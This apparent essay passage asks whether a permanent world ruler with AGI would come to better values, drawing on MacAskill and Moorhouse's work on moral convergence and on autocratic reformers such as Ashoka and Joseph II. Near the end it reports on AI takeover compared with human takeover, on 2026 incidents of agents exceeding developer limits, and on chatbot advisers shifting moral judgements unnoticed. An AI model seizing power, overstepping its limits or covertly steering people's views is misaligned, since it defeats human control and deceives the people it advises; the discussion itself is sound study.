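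A cycle might also gradually weaken if people kept good records. Suppose reformers learned from the campaigns of earlier cycles, and this made each bad period a tenth shorter than the one before. The first would last 700 years, the second 630 and the third 567. However many cycles followed, the bad periods would total less than 7,000 years, and almost every clerk after that would live under the protection that the first reformers won.

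## Whether permanent rulers would come to hold better values

A ruler whom nobody can remove may still be able to rethink their values. Suppose that a ruler in power in 1750 never dies and allows free inquiry. Slavery will end if this ruler comes to see it as wrong and cares enough to act, so moral progress depends on how one person's beliefs and motives change over a very long time.

In his summary of *Convergence and Compromise* on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people think there would be a good chance of a near-best future even if a single person ruled everyone. Some of them don't believe in objective moral truths.

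### The case for moral convergence

The hope that permanent rulers would come to hold better values usually rests on moral convergence. The simplest argument for convergence starts from moral realism, which *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines as the view that there are objective facts about value, true whatever anyone thinks. If such facts exist and careful thought tends to reveal them, people who begin with different values should end with similar ones, much as mathematicians in different countries reach the same answer to a problem. On this view, a slave owner and an abolitionist who both thought for long enough would agree that slavery is wrong.

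Convergence doesn't strictly need moral truths. Human beings share an evolutionary history and the problems of living in groups, and these might steer their reflection in the same direction. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* treats the question of whether humans would converge as an empirical one, on which realists and anti-realists (who deny that there are objective moral facts) could agree. The two questions together give four possibilities for a ruler who reflects:

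| | Reflecting minds converge | Reflecting minds diverge |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | Most rulers would probably learn the truth in the end | Some rulers would find the truth and others would reason their way into error |
| There are no moral truths | Most rulers would reach the same view, wherever they began | Each ruler's values would improve only by that ruler's own standards |

Who takes power matters little only if different rulers would come to hold the same values. Some AI safety researchers hope for this. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes a group who say that if advanced AI is built correctly, it shouldn't matter who builds it, because the outcome should not depend on the starting point. In response to *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one reader flatly denies that all human values would converge on reflection.

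Convergence would also weaken the argument that many different values could last for millions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that all "philosophically ambitious" institutions might eventually behave in much the same way, either because moral realism is true or because distant agents compromise, expecting others to reason as they do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that their claim would then hold only for institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions, and they hope such institutions would be rare. They also allow that most humans might reach fairly similar ideas of the good if they thought for long enough.

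A ruler who wanted to keep slavery forever would then have to avoid certain lines of thought forever. An institution could do this by banning philosophy. But a ruler who merely happened to favour slavery, and was willing to think about it, would eventually stop favouring it.

### Why past agreement may not continue

In their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that wide convergence is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions. Wide convergence in their sense requires most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good, and to want to promote the good whatever it turns out to be. A ruler who wants prosperous subjects, and would go on wanting this after learning that something else mattered more, doesn't meet the second requirement.

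People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement reveals little about what people ultimately want. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that what matters is getting what you want will both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might prefer a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly anything left to want, which the second might regard as a disaster.

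People also have reasons to conform, and outward conformity can turn into sincere belief. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. But pressure caused this change, and nobody could put similar pressure on a permanent ruler.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that humanity has barely begun to reflect. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres will be close together whichever way they go, so their closeness is no reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles. If their directions differ by five degrees, they will be less than a metre apart after 10 metres but nearly nine miles apart after 100 miles.

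However, the comparison assumes open ground. Two people walking down into the same valley get closer as they go. The two sides disagree about whether moral reflection is more like a plain or a valley. The comparison therefore shows that present agreement is weak evidence for convergence, but it is not itself evidence against convergence.

Past moral progress looks like better evidence, since attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have changed in similar ways in many countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that we would expect to approve of the values that produced us, whatever they were. They also offer three explanations of the trend that give no reason to expect more of it:

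- Liberal values may have spread by luck. If China had industrialised first or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, some other set of values might have spread instead.
- Industrial economies may reward liberal and egalitarian societies. This would stop when human labour no longer had economic value.
- Globalisation may have rewarded conformity, because shared values make trade easier and war less likely.

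None of the three would help the subjects of a permanent ruler much. The ruler of 1750 took power before most of the liberal wave, could run the economy with AI workers, and has no foreign partners to please.

The record of moral progress is also mixed. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the growth of imprisonment as another possible moral decline. They accept that each example is disputable, but people tend to notice the wrongs their society has stopped committing more readily than the ones it has started.

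### What better advice and more wealth would change

A ruler with AGI could reflect in ways that nobody can today. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are only just able to do philosophy. AI systems might be much better at moral reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

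Much moral disagreement is about facts, and advice could do a lot to resolve it. Eighteenth-century defenders of slavery often claimed that Africans could not govern themselves and that abolition would ruin the economy. An honest adviser could have shown a ruler that both claims were false, and a ruler whose support for slavery depended on them would then have given it up.

Other disagreements would remain, because people may start from different intuitions and may trust different ways of reflecting. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes what could happen when people have to restate their values in terms of a new scientific picture of the world. Values that looked almost identical might end up far apart, or apparently opposed values might turn out to concern the same underlying thing. For instance, two rulers who both prized freedom might have to decide whether a digital clerk built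 to enjoy obeying is free, and their old idea of freedom might not settle it.

A ruler might also not want to follow the advice. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, you are buying your partner a birthday present and suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you would no longer see any reason to favour your partner over a stranger. Few people would spend the money differently because of this suspicion. A ruler could also be told an argument's conclusion without being persuaded by it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

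The priest would need years of education. This is a serious difficulty if an adviser has only an afternoon, but less so if the adviser has a thousand years and the ruler is willing to continue the lessons.

Wealth gives a separate reason for hope. Most people care mainly about themselves and a little about others, but there is a limit to how much anyone can usefully spend on personal comfort. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction is

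*U* = 100 ln(*x*) + *y*

where *x* is spending on the ruler, *y* is spending on other people, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of personal spending adds 100/*x*, which falls below 1 once *x* passes 100. After that, every further unit does more for the ruler's satisfaction if it goes to others. With a budget of 1,000, the ruler would give away 90% of it, and with a budget of a million, 99.99%. Very weak concern for slaves could be enough to free them if the ruler were rich enough not to miss their labour.

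MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument has some force, but they point out that selfish desires need not level off. Someone might want to collect galaxies, or to have twice as many shrines to themselves. They also note that billionaires give about $50 billion a year to charity, roughly 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because billionaires reinvest most of their income. A footnote to the version in *Better Futures* estimates that charity makes up perhaps 20% to 50% of what they actually spend. A desire to spend on others also wouldn't guarantee that the spending did them any good, since a ruler with a misguided ideology could devote nearly everything to it and feel entirely unselfish.

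### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in writing for much of his life, but he enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. A ruler who learned the moral truth might likewise fail to act on it.

Philosophers disagree about whether believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motivation to avoid it. Internalists hold that it does, though other motives may be stronger. Externalists hold that someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong and feel no aversion to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that neither view guarantees a good outcome. If externalism is true, a ruler could learn that slavery is wrong and be unmoved. If internalism is true, a ruler who benefited from slavery would have a reason not to look into whether it is wrong, because the knowledge would be uncomfortable.

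This is half of their main argument. They expect that if there are moral truths, most people would find the correct view strange, even alien, and so be reluctant to act on it. If there are none, they see little reason for different people's views to converge.

They illustrate the second half with two people who, after long reflection, both become classical utilitarians, which means they want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. The two still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of the vast range of possible experiences are best. If no fact settles these questions, nothing would make their answers converge. People can also choose different methods of reflection. If one person trusts strong intuitions over simple theories and another does the opposite, each will think the other's conclusions badly reasoned.

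Even if convergence were likely under good conditions, those conditions might never arrive. Evolutionary competition might shape the future without anyone choosing it, or a false idea might spread so effectively that nobody who heard it could give it up. An early lock-in could also leave later decision-makers unable to produce a good future.

### How much convergence abolition would need

Realists have good replies to parts of this argument. The fact that people disagree now doesn't show that they would still disagree after reflection. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan defines a fundamental moral disagreement as one that would persist among people who were rational, willing to change their minds and fully informed of the non-moral facts. Many philosophers have argued that such disagreements would refute moral realism. But nobody has met those conditions, and if humanity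 has hardly begun to reflect, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say, we have little evidence about which disagreements would remain.

People can also come to accept a strange conclusion through steps that don't seem strange. Most people in 1750 would have found the moral opinions of 2026 bizarre. Their descendants mostly came to hold those opinions without feeling that they were being asked to accept something alien, although this took more than one generation.

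Some moral realists also have an account of how knowing what is good might motivate people to pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the view that goodness is a property of certain conscious experiences, and that anyone who has such an experience is directly aware of its goodness. If so, rulers might discover part of what is good by exploring what they enjoy. They see some merit in this view but think nobody should be confident of it. Even if it is true, rulers would learn about their own happiness much more directly than about anyone else's, and a ruler could live in bliss while keeping other people enslaved.

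The most important reply does not depend on moral realism. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether humanity would reach a future at least half as good as the best one it could feasibly achieve, and they think this is a narrow target. Moral progress requires only improvement on the status quo, which is far easier to achieve. The two utilitarians may never agree about which experience is best, but neither would keep slaves. Nor would someone who cares most about freedom, or most people who care about equality or human dignity. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a reflective ruler would create the best possible world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the ruler would abolish slavery.

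This matters more for wrongs that thoughtful people still disagree about. Views about the digital clerks might depend on a theory of consciousness and on whether it is wrong to create a being that wants to serve, so ten careful rulers might give several different answers.

An anti-realist can still call some of these answers better. MacAskill suggests in *Better Futures* that an anti-realist can replace the realist's idea of the correct moral view with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. On this account, a ruler makes progress by dropping opinions that depended on false beliefs or on never having heard the other side. But the account leaves open whose reflection sets the standard. A ruler might reflect with complete honesty, become more consistent, and conclude that the weak deserve contempt. This would be progress by the ruler's standard. We would consider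 it a catastrophe and could sincerely say that the ruler had become worse, but an anti-realist has no neutral standard for settling the disagreement.

### What has pushed societies to improve

Private reflection was only part of the reason slavery was abolished. Organised protest, material interests, open debate and the pressure to justify oneself also contributed, and MacAskill emphasises the last two. All four influenced abolition in the British Empire, but they would work differently under a ruler whom nobody could threaten.

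| Cause | In British abolition | Under an unthreatened ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Open debate | Campaigners published the testimony of sailors and former slaves | Survives if the ruler allows it |
| Pressure to justify oneself | Members of Parliament had to defend the trade in public | Survives if the ruler cares what somebody thinks |
| Organised protest | About 390,000 people signed petitions in 1792, and a great uprising in Jamaica began in 1831 | Informs the ruler but can't force a decision |
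| Material interests | Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, which helped to buy off their opposition | Survives if the ruler gains from reform |

Petitions and uprisings lose the most influence under permanent rulers, because their effect came largely from what might happen if Parliament ignored them. Debate loses less, because arguments can convince people without force behind them, though whether powerful people listen often depends on force.

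Some rulers would still want approval. A ruler who hoped for sincere admiration might find it hard to ignore subjects who thought slavery shameful. That pressure would disappear if the ruler could design subjects to admire him anyway.

Security would also remove some obstacles to reform. Past rulers have often tolerated an injustice because the people who profited from it commanded the army or collected the taxes. A ruler with loyal AI staff could free every slave in the world without fearing the slave owners. A ruler who faced no threats would therefore be freer to act on their own values, and the effect on moral progress would depend on whether those values were better or worse than the ones the threats had enforced.

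### Moral progress as a counter-attractor

A recent debate about cultural evolution suggests that losing outside pressure could be a serious problem. In *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, Singh (2025) tries to explain why societies with little contact develop strikingly similar traditions, including shamans, dance songs, heroic tales, belief in supernatural punishment and systems of justice. Singh calls these traditions "super-attractors" and treats them as equilibria that cultures return to because people keep practices that seem useful for their goals.

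*Moral progress as a counter-attractor*, a commentary published in July 2026, argues that this model explains cultural convergence but not moral progress. When societies extended moral status to more people or gave up cruel punishments, they acted on principle rather than narrow self-interest. The commentary identifies three supports for these changes: empathy, people's ability to overrule their first reactions through reflection, and institutions that preserve the gains.

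In the commentary, societies drift toward self-interest unless they keep working against it. This is nearly the opposite of the view held by optimists about convergence, who expect reflecting minds to move naturally toward moral truth. A ruler might keep the first two supports, empathy and reflection, since permanent power rules out neither. But the institutions would last only as long as the ruler chose to keep them.

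A toy calculation shows how moral concern could decline without the institutions that sustain it. Suppose a society's concern for outsiders is scored from 0 to 100. Each decade, self-interest removes a tenth of the current score, while courts, schools and campaigns add five points. The score will settle at 50, where the two effects balance. If a ruler then abolished the institutions, the score would fall to 25 within about 66 years, even if nobody offered a new argument for cruelty.

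The commentary interprets history and doesn't measure how strong these pulls are. Some reforms also seem to become easier to sustain with time. Once a country has abolished slavery, it no longer has slave owners with fortunes to defend, so the interests opposed to abolition grow weaker. If most reforms are like this, a ruler would need to make the effort only once.

### Reform from above

Autocrats have sometimes carried out great reforms. Alexander II of Russia freed about 23 million serfs in 1861, two years before Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation, but he was under pressure to do so. Russia had just lost the Crimean War, and in 1856 he warned the nobles of Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. An immortal ruler of the whole world would not be under pressure from military defeat or the threat of revolt.

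Catherine the Great had better advice than most rulers. She corresponded with Voltaire, drew on Montesquieu in her plans for Russian law, and had long private conversations with Denis Diderot when he visited in the winter of 1773. Serfdom nevertheless spread under her rule. Catherine had come to power in a coup and depended on nobles who owned serfs, so we can't tell whether Diderot failed to persuade her or whether she agreed but didn't dare to act. It would be a bad sign about permanent rulers if she was unpersuaded, but a fairly good one if she was only afraid, since they wouldn't have to fear being overthrown.

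The Habsburg ruler Joseph II gave Bohemian serfs their personal freedom in 1781 and tried in 1789 to replace their compulsory labour with money payments. The landowners resisted, and after Joseph died in 1790, his brother repealed the second reform within months. Joseph's death helped preserve an injustice, and the peasants would probably have been better off if he had been immortal and had loyal AI staff.

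The Indian emperor Ashoka may come closest to being a ruler improved by reflection alone. After conquering Kalinga around 260 BC, he had inscriptions carved that expressed remorse for the slaughter and renounced further conquest. The people he had defeated could not have forced him to do this. His inscriptions also urge kindness to slaves and servants. But he did not abolish slavery, kept the death penalty and did not give Kalinga back. Most of what we know about his change of heart also comes from his own inscriptions.

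The cases of four famous rulers can't show how often power leads to reform, and all four had rivals and grew old, as a permanent ruler might not. They do show that an autocrat's conscience can matter, though Ashoka seems to have stopped well short of the reforms that would have required him to give up the most.

### The character of people who seize power

Ashoka inherited an empire, though later legends say he killed his brothers to get it. A future world ruler might have to fight much harder for the position, and MacAskill worries that the contest might select for traits such as sadism and psychopathy. His evidence is thin. His bibliography lists two general pieces on the psychology of dictators, one from Scientific American, and neither title suggests that the piece compares dictators with other people.

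The reasoning is plausible without them, but its strength depends on how much more likely people with these traits are to end up ruling the world, which nobody has measured. Suppose 2% of people have these traits to a dangerous degree. If they were five times as likely as others to end up ruling, there would be about a 9% chance that the ruler was one of them. The chance would be 29% if they were 20 times as likely, and 67% if they were 100 times as likely.

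Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, makes a similar argument but gives a reason why power might improve its holder. People with dark traits often harm others because it is useful to them. A ruler who was already secure and extremely rich would have less to gain from harming others, and so might behave better than before taking power. This reasoning applies to ruthless people but not to sadists, who want the harm itself.

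Bad values may also make people resist reflecting on them. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that malevolence and ideological fanaticism may both have this effect. Some people with cruel impulses would get rid of them if they could, but others endorse them and regard empathy as weakness. Fanatical ideologies forbid their followers to question them and treat doubters as evil. A fanatic may also think it good to make the wicked suffer. In a pilot survey that the post's author mentions in the comments, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. The comment gives no sample size, and people who agree with a survey statement might never act on it, but a ruler who held this view could act on it without anyone else's agreement.

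In what he describes as a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that rule by an AI system would be less bad than rule by a human usurper. Developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness, and he thinks a human is more likely to act from sadism or revenge. If an AI system seized power, its training would have failed, but Davidson thinks the failure would mainly be that the system didn't accept human control, and that its other values might have survived. The incidents of 2026, in which agents exceeded the limits their developers had set, are evidence about whether AI systems accept human control, but much weaker evidence about their other values.

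Davidson also warns that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done, which could leave them with drives of no moral value. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the note recalled that several people there, unlike Davidson, had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover.

### A ruler with excellent advisers

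The most favorable scenario for permanent human rule is a ruler who takes advice from AI systems wiser than any person. Davidson thinks such a ruler could avoid the disastrous blunders he otherwise expects from human rulers. The AI advisers could expose false beliefs, describe the lives of slaves in unbearable detail, and argue for abolition in the form the ruler would find easiest to follow.

But an adviser that can persuade a ruler of the truth could probably also persuade the ruler of falsehoods. In the experiment with 53 people, a chatbot could shift moral judgements in either direction without anyone noticing. So a ruler's change of mind would be good evidence of progress only if the adviser was aiming at the truth, and the ruler would have limited ability to check this.

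The ruler would also choose the adviser's purpose. In an interview quoted in the comments on *Two sources of human misalignment*, Karnofsky imagines someone who builds an AI to promote their religion rather than help them question it. He sees no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after becoming powerful.

The ruler therefore has to ask an open question, the advisers have to reach a good answer, and the ruler has to act on it. If the chances of these are 30%, 60% and 40%, the chance of all three is about 7%. If the ruler faced these odds afresh every century, the chance of at least one success would rise to 53% after 1,000 years and to more than 99.9% after 10,000. A long reign would then be a great advantage, so long as the ruler didn't later change back.

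If the three chances reflect the ruler's settled character and the way the advisers were built, the overall chance stays at 7% forever, because a ruler who won't ask the question this century won't ask it in any later one. Real rulers would presumably fall between these extremes. Ageing, defeat and new colleagues have led many people to change settled opinions, but a secure and ageless ruler would experience little of that unless he arranged it.

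A permanent ruler could arrange for some criticism of his own views. He might appoint advisers whose only task was to argue against him, require himself to answer them in public, and permanently give up the power to dismiss them. A ruler willing to do this would already have much of the humility the arrangement was meant to produce. If the major powers created the ruler by agreement, however, they could make independent advisers a condition of the deal while they still had the military power to refuse it.
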